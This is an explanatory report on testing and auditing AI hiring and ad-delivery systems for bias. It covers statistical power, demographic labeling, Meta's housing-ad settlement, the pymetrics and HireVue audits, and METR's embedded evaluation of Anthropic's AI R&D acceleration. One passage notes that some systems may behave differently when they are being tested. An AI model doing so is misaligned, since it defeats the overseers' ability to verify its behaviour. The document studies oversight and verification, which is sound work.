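The Michigan researchers had thousands of sepsis cases. The invented test of the résumé screener had only 400 qualified people of each sex, and it found false rejection rates of 5% for men and 8% for women. A second test with different applicants would give somewhat different figures. If *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the two false rejection rates and *n* is the number of qualified people in each group, the standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary between such tests, is

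√[(*f*₁(1 − *f*₁) + *f*₂(1 − *f*₂)) / *n*]

For the screener, the standard error of the gap is √[(0.0475 + 0.0736) / 400], or 1.74 percentage points. The 95% interval is the measured gap of 3 points plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about −0.4 to 6.4 points. It includes zero, so the test cannot rule out that the screener treats qualified men and women equally.

The results still cast doubt on the vendor's advertised rate of 5% for women, because the 95% interval for the women's rate alone is about 5.3% to 10.7%. Both sexes could have a true rate of 6.5%, for example, in which case the treatment would be equal but the advertised figure would be wrong.

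Nor does the interval show that the treatment is equal. If the true rates really are 5% and 8%, a test of this size has only about a 41% chance of finding a statistically significant gap. That chance is called the test's power, and researchers often aim for 80%. The number of qualified people needed in each group is then

*n* = 7.84 × [*f*₁(1 − *f*₁) + *f*₂(1 − *f*₂)] / (*f*₁ − *f*₂)²

where 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², and 0.84 is the value that corresponds to 80% power. For the screener, *n* is about 1,055. If 40% of applicants are qualified, the tester needs about 2,640 applicants of each sex. Smaller gaps and rarer errors require many more:

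| Men's rate | Women's rate | Qualified people needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 1,055 |
| 5% | 6.5% | 3,770 |
| 0.5% | 0.8% | 11,250 |
| 0.05% | 0.08% | 113,000 |

In the first, third and fourth rows, a qualified woman is 1.6 times as likely as a qualified man to be wrongly rejected. When these errors are ten times rarer, the tester needs roughly ten times as many people to detect the same ratio.

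Even a large test can include too few people from a small group to detect a difference in error rates. Suppose a minority makes up 5% of applicants, 40% of each group is qualified, and the product wrongly rejects 8% of qualified minority applicants and 5% of other qualified applicants. To detect this difference, the tester needs about 660 qualified people from the minority, which means about 33,000 applicants. Adding applicants from the majority hardly helps, because most of the uncertainty comes from the smaller group.

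A vendor that wants to avoid bad news has a reason to run a small test and announce that it found no significant difference. The vendor would be more informative if it said how large the gap could be. If both groups' true rates are 5%, a test with about 3,650 qualified people per group would typically give a confidence interval extending one percentage point either side of the measured gap, and the vendor could say that any gap is probably no larger than one percentage point.

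Face recognition testers have an advantage because they can compare every photo with every other, while a résumé yields only one decision. Photos of 2,600 people make about 3.4 million pairs, enough to expect around 100 false matches at a rate of 3 in 100,000. The pairs are not fully independent, since one person with a common sort of face can cause many of the errors.

### What can outside testing miss?

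A rejected applicant can't test a résumé screener that has no public interface. The employer can, but it rarely finds out how a rejected applicant would have done in the job, whereas the Michigan hospital learned which patients had sepsis whether or not the model flagged them. The employer would have to pay people to assess a sample of the rejected résumés.

If outsiders can submit their own résumés, they can send each one twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's. Any consistent difference in the results must then come from the name, and the outsiders don't have to decide who is qualified. However, this test would miss a screener that ignores names but marks down career breaks, which may be more common among women.

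The vendor can also restrict testing by contract. Its terms could forbid customers from submitting invented applicants or publishing what they find. Under such terms, an employer that learned the screener rejects too many qualified women could be sued for warning other employers.

Even a large test can miss rare failures. If a tester tries *n* randomly chosen cases and sees no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. At that rate, about 5% of such tests would show no failures. After 1,000 clean cases, the limit is 0.3%, or up to 3,000 failures a year for a screener that reads a million résumés annually. To bring the limit down to 1 in 10,000, the tester needs 30,000 clean cases. These limits apply only to the kinds of résumés tested. If the screener fails on an unusual file format that nobody thought to include, more tests of ordinary résumés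 won't reveal it.

Some systems may behave differently when they are being tested, so good test results do not guarantee the same behavior in use. An outside test that finds a problem often cannot show what caused it, which is one reason some researchers argue that black-box access is not enough.

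## Where do the test data and demographic labels come from?

Testing a claim about bias requires data as well as access to the product. The tester needs to know each person's demographic group to compute selection rates by group, and also needs the correct outcomes to compute false rejection rates. For the résumé screener, that means knowing who was really qualified. Vendors often have neither the group labels nor the correct outcomes.

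Someone other than the vendor usually has the record of the correct outcome, if one exists. An employer learns how the people it hired performed but may never tell the vendor. To learn which rejected applicants were qualified, the employer would have to assess a sample of them itself. In the invented test, only 32 of the 620 rejected women were qualified, so a random sample of 100 of them would include about five qualified women.

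Collecting demographic data raises legal problems too. For example, American law generally forbids lenders from asking credit card applicants their race, but requires many mortgage lenders to ask. Vendors of hiring software typically receive résumés that don't state race or sex, and they may prefer not to know, since having this information could lead to accusations that they used it.

### Who picks the test set?

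Suppose that the screener's problem with women comes entirely from career breaks. It wrongly rejects 20% of qualified people who have taken one, whatever their sex, but far more of the qualified women have taken one:

| Qualified applicants | Men rejected | Women rejected |
|---|---|---|
| With a career break | 4 of 20 (20%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Without a career break | 16 of 380 (4.2%) | 12 of 300 (4%) |
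| All | 20 of 400 (5%) | 32 of 400 (8%) |

A vendor that tests only résumés without gaps can truthfully report that the tool wrongly rejected about 4% of the qualified men and 4% of the qualified women in its test set. The vendor may have an innocent reason for leaving out résumés with gaps, such as a program that misreads their dates. Customers will still assume the figures apply to their own applicants, but among those applicants the tool rejects a larger share of qualified women than of qualified men.

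An auditor who recalculates the rates from the vendor's file will also get 4.2% and 4%, and can honestly sign the result. A cryptographic proof over committed data has the same limit, since it can show that a particular model produced these rates on a particular set of résumés, but not that the résumés were chosen fairly.

The obvious remedy is to have someone other than the vendor choose the test data, as NIST does with face images that developers never see. An auditor could wait until the résumé screener's vendor has committed to a model, then pick three customers and a month and draw a random sample from all the applications those customers received that month. The auditor would still have to trust that the customers' records are complete. If the vendor must choose the test set itself, it can at least publish how many résumés it excluded and why.

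### How can a tester find out who belongs to which group?

The most direct way to get demographic labels is to ask people for them. Many American employers invite applicants to state their race and sex on a voluntary form kept apart from the application. Applicants know their own race and sex better than any program does, but some leave the form blank, and those who expect discrimination have the most reason to. If the résumés of those who leave it blank differ from the rest, error rates based only on applicants who answered will be inaccurate for the whole applicant pool.

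When they have no answers, American testers often infer race with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It uses Census figures to combine two clues, a person's surname and where that person lives:

P(race | surname, area) = P(race | surname) × P(area | race) ÷ the sum of the same product over all races

In a made-up example, 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are White. One of them lives in an area that is home to 3 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 10,000 White Americans. Multiplying the surname percentages by these rates gives 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for Black and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for White, so the probability that this person is Black is 1.2/(1.2 + 0.6), or 67%. For someone with the same surname in an area that is home to the same fraction of each group, the probability stays at 40%. A tester who assigns each person to the group with a probability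 above 50% would label the first person Black and the second White.

Even if these probabilities are exactly right, a third of the people like the first person are White and get the wrong label. The formula also assumes that, within a racial group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live. People who took a spouse's surname, or who live where few others in their racial group do, are more likely to be mislabeled.

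Such mistakes tend to hide bias. Suppose a screener wrongly rejects 8% of qualified Black applicants and 5% of qualified White ones. If a third of the people labeled Black are White, and a tenth of those labeled White are Black, the tester will measure about 7% and 5.3%. The measured gap is then 1.7 points instead of 3, and the tester needs about 3,130 qualified people in each group to detect it, rather than about 1,055. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, also warn that testers who ignore inference errors may underestimate disparities. But the arithmetic assumes that mislabeled people are typical of their true group. If the screener's decisions depend on the surnames or addresses themselves, BISG could exaggerate the gap.

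A tester can also use labels already held by a trusted third party, such as a statistics office or research group. The vendor sends its decisions under ID numbers, and the third party matches them with its labels and returns only the rates. The vendor never learns anyone's race, but a leak at the third party would expose both the labels and the decisions.

### Can two parties compute a rate without pooling their data?

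Secure multi-party computation lets the vendor and the label-holder calculate a result together while each keeps its data secret. Suppose the vendor knows whether the screener rejected each applicant (*x* is 1 if it did and 0 if not), and the label-holder knows whether each applicant is a qualified woman (*y* is 1 if she is and 0 if not). The number of wrongly rejected women is the sum of *x* × *y* over all applicants.

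Each party splits each of its numbers into two shares that look random. To hide a 1, for example, the vendor might pick 734 at random, send it to the label-holder and keep 267. The shares add up to 1,001, which becomes 1 if the parties agree to keep only the last three digits of every sum. Neither share reveals anything by itself. Addition is easy because each party can add up the shares it holds, and the two then combine only their totals.

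Multiplication needs a trick. The parties first obtain shares of two random numbers *a* and *b*, which neither of them knows, and of the product *ab*. They then reveal *d* = *x* − *a* and *e* = *y* − *b*, which give nothing away because *a* and *b* are random. Since *x* = *a* + *d* and *y* = *b* + *e*,

*xy* = *ab* + *ae* + *bd* + *de*

and each party can work out its share of the right-hand side from what it already has. They do this for every applicant, using new random numbers each time, add up the shares and reveal only the total. Both learn that the screener wrongly rejected 32 qualified women, but the vendor doesn't learn which of the people it rejected they were.

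Cryptographers have known such techniques since the 1980s. Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues applied them to fairness in *Blind Justice* (2018). In their design, people split their own sensitive data between a company and a regulator, so that neither can read it. The company and regulator can together check whether a model is fair, train a fair one, or verify later that a decision came from the model they checked.

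The method keeps the inputs secret but doesn't check that they are accurate. A vendor could enter a 0 for a woman it had rejected, or leave her out. If the two parties collude, they can reconstruct everything. Even if they don't, the total for a very small group can expose individuals.

### What did Meta agree to measure?

Meta used BISG when a legal settlement required it to measure racial differences in who saw housing ads on its platforms. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms* page, the government sued on June 21, 2022, alleging that Meta's algorithms for delivering housing ads relied partly on characteristics protected by the Fair Housing Act. The court approved a settlement six days later. Meta denied wrongdoing but paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Act at the time. It also stopped using one advertising tool for housing ads and agreed to build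 what it called the Variance Reduction System.

The system compares each group's share of an ad's showings with a baseline, which is the group's share of all ads that eligible users saw in the previous 30 days. The "variance" is half the sum of the absolute differences. If men make up 50% of the baseline but receive 40% of an ad's showings, the variance is (10% + 10%)/2, or 10%. Meta sells each opportunity to show an ad by auction, and the system raises or lowers the ad's bid for different users to bring the shares closer to the baseline.

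Meta takes users' sex from their profiles and uses BISG, with a 50% threshold, to sort users into four racial groups. It also adds random noise to the racial counts, a technique called differential privacy, so that nobody can infer an individual's estimated race from the totals.

Meta and the government agreed on targets in January 2023 and raised them in steps over that year. Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed and pays, and that the Justice Department accepted, checked the results every four months. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), its fifth report, gives these figures for May to August 2024:

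| Share of housing ads with a variance of | At least 300 showings: target | Achieved | Over 1,000 showings: target | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or less, by sex | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| 5% or less, by sex | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| 10% or less, by estimated race | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| 5% or less, by estimated race | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met all eight targets, and its margin on race was wider than before. In the last four months of 2023, Guidehouse had found that 81.3% of the ads with at least 300 showings were within the 10% limit for race, and 58.8% were within the 5% limit.

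### How much did the reviewer verify?

Guidehouse recalculated Meta's percentages and found no difference. It started from the totals that Meta supplied for each ad, so it could catch a mistake in the formula but not a false count.

Guidehouse did test part of the process behind those totals by having Meta process 10 million invented users and 10,000 invented housing ads. The two companies' counts of users in each racial group differed by at most about 0.02%, which is good evidence that Meta had implemented BISG as described. The test couldn't measure how often BISG mislabels real users, because Guidehouse had built the invented ones from Census figures.

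The choice of threshold also affected the results on the invented data. When Guidehouse raised it from 50% to 60%, the share of ads within the 10% limit rose from 78.05% to 80.54%, while the share within the 5% limit fell from 53.48% to 52.20%. Those shifts are about as large as the margins by which Meta had met its race targets in late 2023. Guidehouse considered 50% reasonable because it is common practice. The privacy noise had less effect overall, but one ad's variance ranged from 3.12% to 14.07% in repeated runs on the same data.

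Imana and colleagues tested the system independently by buying ads like any other customer. They ran the same ads with and without it, switching it on by declaring an ad to be about housing. They took race labels from North Carolina's public voter records and built audiences with Black voters from some areas and White voters from others, so they could infer viewers' race from Meta's reports of where people saw an ad.

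Without the system, the variance by race was above 10% in all 18 comparisons. With it, the variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. This is the best outside evidence that the system does what Meta agreed to. But the researchers couldn't see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it from the average results of the ads that ran with the system on, which may have made those ads look closer to the baseline than they were.

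With the system on, ads reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and advertisers paid 12.02% more for each 1,000 people reached.

The housing results don't seem to carry over to other ads. *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023) announced that Meta had voluntarily extended the system to American job and credit ads in October 2023. When the researchers declared an ad for a hair product to be about housing, 43% to 44% of its showings went to Black users. When they declared it to be a job or credit ad, the share was 55% to 60%, not far below the 60% to 65% without the system. They tested only one ad, with three audiences, but Meta had published no targets for job or credit ads against which anyone could check the results.

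The agreed measure can miss unequal delivery because it counts showings, not people. If the baseline is half men and half women, an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman has a variance of zero. The targets also count every ad equally, regardless of size. In a sample of about 32,900 political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of all showings. If housing ads are similar, Meta could have left its largest ads uncorrected and still met a target of 81% of ads. Imana and colleagues showed that the terms allow this, but they did not show that Meta did it. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, objects that the system also ignores disability, national origin and combinations such as being both Black and female.

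Court oversight was due to run until June 27, 2026, according to the Justice Department. The department's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists no report after the fifth, which Guidehouse revised in December 2024. Meta promised to post further reports on its page, but that page has no update after December 2023. Neither page therefore has any figures for the last 22 months of the agreement. Meta may have met its targets throughout and may still be running the system, but an outsider would have to buy test ads to find out.

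### How does Airbnb label its guests?

Airbnb chose a different kind of label, perceived race, for Project Lighthouse, which it launched in the United States in 2020 with the civil rights group Color Of Change. The project measures whether guests of different perceived races are equally successful at booking. Airbnb sends first names and profile photos to an outside contractor, whose staff record what race they think each person is. Airbnb also removes detail from the booking records until each one looks the same as several others, which makes it harder to link a label to an account.

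Perceived race suits this purpose because hosts can discriminate only on what they see. For the résumé screener, the right label depends on the claim. Testing whether it reacts to names requires the race each name suggests, while testing whether it disadvantages Black applicants overall requires applicants' self-reported race.

Airbnb started the project voluntarily, and no court set targets for it or approved a reviewer. Outsiders therefore have to take more on trust than they did with Meta's housing figures, even though Airbnb's labels may suit the question it was studying better.

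### What does EU law allow?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally forbids companies to process data about racial or ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation, with exceptions such as explicit consent. Sex and age are not on that list, so the screener's vendor can record applicants' sex on an ordinary legal basis but needs an exception to record their ethnicity. Consent is an unreliable exception in hiring, because applicants may fear that refusing will count against them.

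Article 10(5) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, added an exception for this purpose that lets the vendor of a high-risk system use such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and when other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not suffice. The vendor must restrict access to the data, may not share it with other parties, and must delete it once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to lower-risk systems and to companies that use AI rather than build it, as part of the package that postponed the high-risk requirements.

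These conditions protect applicants but make outside checks harder. Read literally, they stop a vendor that relies on the exception from showing the ethnicity data to an independent auditor, who would see only the resulting rates. Once the vendor deletes the data, nobody can repeat the test. An organization that holds the labels under its own legal basis could keep them and use multi-party computation to check the vendor's rates, although a regulator might still decide that exchanging encrypted shares counts as passing on personal data.

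## What can an auditor under a non-disclosure agreement see and say?

Under a non-disclosure agreement, an auditor promises not to reveal what the vendor shows them. In return, the auditor may examine code, training data and internal test results that outside testers can't see, and talk to the staff who produced them. The public learns only what the agreement lets the auditor publish, so the audit's value to the public depends on the agreement's terms as well as the auditor's skill.

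### Which terms matter?

Suppose the résumé screener's vendor hires an auditor and chooses what the contract covers. The auditor could accurately report that the tool passes if the contract covers only the four-fifths rule, or that it wrongly rejects men and women at different rates if the contract covers false rejection rates.

The scope also determines whose methods the auditor uses. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, describes its members' practice in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). It separates confirmation, in which outsiders check the developer's own evaluation, from robustness assessments, in which they choose their own methods. An auditor hired only to confirm the screener's results would rely on the vendor's choice of test data, even if that data omitted career breaks. The Forum also concedes that outsiders may be unable to repeat a test exactly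 if doing so would reveal a company's sensitive intellectual property.

Access matters too, because an auditor who can search the vendor's files may find the nine test runs that the vendor didn't publish, while one who receives only documents the vendor selected probably won't. Much also depends on whether the vendor can refuse a request and whether the auditor can report the refusal.

A vendor that can veto publication can suppress an unfavorable report and hire another auditor. Suppose each auditor independently has a 20% chance of missing the screener's bias. A vendor that secretly hires three has a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of getting at least one clean report. Removing the veto prevents this. So does announcing every audit before it starts, much as NIST's rules stop a developer from withdrawing after submitting its software.

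Even without a veto, a vendor may be able to redact parts of the report. It needs some right to do so, or the auditor could publish its code. But a broad right can let the vendor remove a result, such as the false rejection rate for women, while leaving in the auditor's conclusion that the rate is acceptable.

The auditor should therefore be free to disclose that something is missing and whether the conclusions depended on it. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of advanced AI systems, publishes such statements. After METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, METR's Lucas Sato listed the redactions: details of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. Sato wrote that none had affected the conclusions or the tone. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*,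 which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted otherwise, the companies redacted nothing else important to the conclusions. A reader who trusts METR can infer that the missing passages wouldn't change much.

Such a statement doesn't cover evidence that the vendor never put in the document. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concerned a risk report that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, issued in February 2026. Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions, but the risk report relied heavily on unpublished material, including internal tests and a staff survey, that it only summarized. METR had seen some of this material in other work but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

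Outsiders can't expect to learn the rest in conversation either. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, refers to unreleased models by animal codenames, and tells its staff to base any comment about a company on public information. It also warns them against confirming that they lack access to something, because a listener could work out by elimination what they do have access to. These precautions are sensible for an organization that several competing companies trust with their secrets, but they make the wording of the published report very important.

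### How did two audits of hiring tools differ?

Pymetrics sold employers a screening tool in which applicants played short computer games meant to measure traits such as attention and attitude to risk. It built a model for each employer from how that employer's successful staff played the games, and promised to test each model against the four-fifths rule before use. In 2021 Christo Wilson and colleagues at Northeastern University published an audit of the tool, *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*.

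The auditors mainly checked whether pymetrics did what it promised: whether the code carried out the fairness test correctly, whether the models used applicants' race or sex directly, and whether a careless or dishonest employee could get around the safeguards. Pymetrics gave them source code, documentation and data. The tool passed, with some reservations. The audit did not cover whether people who do well at pymetrics' games also do well at the job.

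Pymetrics paid for the audit, and some of its employees co-authored the paper, an awkward arrangement that the paper disclosed. The dispute was largely over how much a pass meant. "Pymetrics correctly applies the four-fifths rule" is a fair summary of the main result, but a customer could easily take it to mean that pymetrics is fair. That is a much bigger claim, as the résumé screener's results show.

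HireVue sells software that scores recorded job interviews. It hired ORCAA, mathematician Cathy O'Neil's consulting firm, to audit its ready-made assessments for early-career hiring, and announced the result in January 2021. ORCAA asked what could go wrong when employers used the assessments, and for whom. It worked mainly from documents and conversations with people who had a stake in the system, so the audit was closer to a review of HireVue's reasoning than to the code inspection at pymetrics.

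HireVue's announcement quoted the audit as finding that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues." Alex Engler, a Brookings Institution researcher who had read the report, objected that it did not support such a general conclusion. The audit covered one use of the product and did not examine the analysis of candidates' faces, which had attracted much of the criticism. HireVue announced at the same time that it had dropped that feature. People had to accept HireVue's conditions before they could download the report and check the quotation.

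The pymetrics audit is the better evidence because the auditors saw the code and published their methods in detail. But both companies got a favorable sentence that they could easily quote without mentioning the audit's scope. A contract could require the vendor to include the question the auditors examined alongside their answer whenever it advertises an audit, which would be little burden for an honest vendor.

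### What did METR see at Anthropic?

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees. On October 15 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive this access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. The journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that the team had six members. Anthropic gave them company hardware, a place to work and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analyses.

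METR published its first big report under close access three weeks later, on November 5. It had begun the work on August 12, two months before the announcement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) assessed how much faster Anthropic was improving its models and how much of the change was due to AI itself. This matters for safety because a company that uses AI to build better AI faster could advance too quickly for the people who are supposed to check it.

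According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic could decline individual requests (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026), but METR got more access than it had expected. METR neither asked for nor received permission to run the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's records for their scores, much as Guidehouse relied on Meta's totals.

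METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a factor closer to 1.3 or 3. Most, but not all, of the team held this view. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

Part of the evidence is public. Anthropic keeps its own version of an index from the research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate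 was 1.4. One explanation is that the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would make the later rise look too steep. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

The benchmarks alone are compatible with almost no acceleration or nearly a threefold one. METR settled on "about twice" partly because of other evidence, including evidence that most readers can't see. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR reported that the redactions removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

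Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. In the October announcement, it had given examples of what it couldn't publish, such as information that would help malicious actors and commercially sensitive details about computing power or training. Those categories are narrower than "any non-public information". The reason Anthropic gave METR is still serious, and it is unusual in appealing to the public interest as well as the company's. If the evidence is a list of ways to do AI research faster, publishing it could cause the acceleration that METR was worried about. But outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material fits that description.

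Liam Byrne, chair of the UK House of Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic on November 27 to ask about the redactions. In a reply dated December 4, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, Pip White (2026), refused to give the committee the full report or the missing information. White broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Anthropic's agreement isn't much of a check on those conclusions, since the company supplied the data. It is also unclear which conclusion Anthropic would have preferred, because rapid progress attracts investors but also worries regulators.

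### Was it less than a factor of two?

METR's access also let it compare one of Anthropic's public claims with the private version. In its public Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) paraphrased this for investors as meaning that the work was not yet moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

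The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought it more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

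METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of July 15 was low. The reviewers were less comfortable about Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research, writing that "we think it is plausible that they had crossed" it at the time.

The public sentence was true, at least on Anthropic's central estimate, but it would have been equally true if the estimate had been 1.2, and readers couldn't tell which was the case. It is as if the screener's vendor had measured a false rejection rate of 9.9% and advertised "below 10%". Recalculating the vendor's figures won't reveal this kind of failure of full reporting. Someone has to read the private document and be allowed to describe how it differs from the public sentence, as METR was here.

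METR's "about twice" does not prove the August claim wrong, though, because the two figures use different baselines. The August figure compares Anthropic's research with what it would have been without AI. METR's figure compares the pace of improvement in October with the pace before October 2025, when AI was already helping somewhat, and it includes the effects of causes other than AI. If the pace doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, AI's contribution would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate. Converting that to a comparison with no AI would require knowing how much AI was helping earlier.

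Anthropic also had one of its own models review the August report before publication, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic gave the model access to internal documents, Slack channels and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The review took 24 minutes and began by disclosing the conflict of interest. A company may well catch mistakes this way, but outsiders gain little assurance because the company owns the reviewer.

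### Is METR independent enough?

The blogger SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few people, and Anthropic can at any time take away whatever authority METR has. The post appeared in September, after Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that its shared research center also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thought that the rules for accountants would probably require METR to withdraw.

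METR is more financially independent of the AI companies it assesses than Northeastern was of pymetrics or ORCAA was of HireVue. According to its own account of its finances, METR relies on donations, refuses funding from AI companies and can't accept gifts from employees of frontier AI companies. It does accept a large amount of free use of the companies' models. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) also reports that METR takes no payment for its assessments.

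METR has also published criticism of Anthropic. In May 2026 it judged that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research (METR, 2026). One of its objections was that a staff survey was too small and badly framed to reveal much about the overall risk. The November review also disagreed with Anthropic about whether its models might have crossed the warning threshold. This is decent evidence that friendly relations haven't stopped METR from criticizing Anthropic, though outsiders can't know what it might have put more strongly.

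Gyges has a point about staffing. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks is about 28 person-weeks, which seems reasonable for one well-defined question but far too little to supervise a large company. Embedding six people helps, and Anthropic is also working with other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture.

The objection about authority still stands, because Anthropic granted the access voluntarily and can end it. Ending it would damage the company's reputation, especially after such a public promise, but a company is most likely to accept that damage when it has something serious to hide. A bank can't dismiss its supervisor, so the comparison to bank supervision fails unless a law backs the evaluator.

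Apollo Research, another organization that tests AI systems, proposes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that evaluators use their access to verify or falsify developers' specific safety claims and report the results publicly. It warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, doubts that companies' claims about losing control of AI are precise enough to verify yet. She would rather have evaluators investigate open questions and publish as much of the evidence as possible. Outside scientists would still have to trust the evaluators not to lie, but they could use the evidence to make their own judgments and to tell which evaluators were good.

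That seems to be the right standard. The November report fell short of it, through no obvious fault of METR's, and METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Apollo's approach would suit the résumé screener better, since the claim "5% for men and 5% for women" is precise enough for an auditor to refute. An auditor could also publish the count of 32 rejected women without revealing anything a competitor could use.

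### What do AI Assurance Levels tell a reader?

A January 2026 proposal for auditing frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced general-purpose models, defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) meant to show how strong an audit is. A higher level means that the auditors had better grounds for confidence in their findings, not that the company was safer.

At AAL-1, the auditors work for a limited time and rely heavily on information from the company. A reader can conclude that competent outsiders found the company's claims consistent with what it showed them. At AAL-2, the auditors get deeper access, examine how the company is run as well as its models, and rely less on the company's word. A reader can conclude that the auditors tested the important statements against other evidence. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are meant to hold up even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors. The strongest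 form would require continuous verification, and its results should satisfy a reader who assumes the company is dishonest.

The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The higher levels still need technical work. To audit the résumé screener at those levels, for instance, an auditor would have to show that the vendor hadn't deleted inconvenient applications before the audit or prepared a special version of the model for it.

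METR's work at Anthropic seems to fall around the first two levels. METR went well beyond the company's published documents and interviewed staff, but it took the scores of unreleased models from Anthropic's own records. The levels measure how sure the auditors can be, and readers may have much less assurance. If the vendor can redact the evidence, the public has to trust the auditor's conclusion, even in an AAL-4 audit.

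## Do audits required by law give outsiders something to rely on?

A vendor that hires an auditor voluntarily can choose what the auditor examines and often what the public gets to read. A law can take both choices away. New York City was the first jurisdiction to do this for hiring software, in July 2023, so its Local Law 144 is the longest test of such a mandate. Outsiders have learned little from it because the law requires audits to report selection rates but not error rates, and because each employer decides whether the law applies to its software.

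### What does New York City's law make public?

New York City's Local Law 144 prohibits employers and employment agencies from using an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Under the city's rules, the auditor can't have helped to build or use the tool, or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. As *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) explains, the employer must post a summary of the audit on its website, including the source of the data and each group's impact ratio. It must also tell candidates that it uses the tool.

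The rules require separate figures for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. The auditor may leave out the impact ratio of a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, though the summary still has to give that group's selection rate. For the résumé screener, the part of the summary on sex would look like this:

| | Applicants | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
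|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,000 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Women | 1,000 | 38% | 0.95 |

The summary would not show that the screener wrongly rejects 8% of qualified women and 5% of qualified men, because the law doesn't require anyone to find out who was qualified. The law also sets no minimum impact ratio. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that employers have no duty under the law to act on a disparity. An employer could comply with Local Law 144 with an impact ratio of 0.5 or 0.95, although publishing a ratio of 0.5 might invite a lawsuit under other laws.

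The impact ratio also depends on whether the auditor examines the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it, which the rules don't settle, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). Suppose a screener advances 400 men and 380 women from equal numbers of applicants, and a recruiter then interviews half of those men but only 40% of those women. The impact ratio is 0.95 for the tool but 0.76 for the whole process, because 200 men and 152 women get interviews. Applicants presumably care about the ratio for the whole process, but a vendor can be held only to the ratio for its tool.

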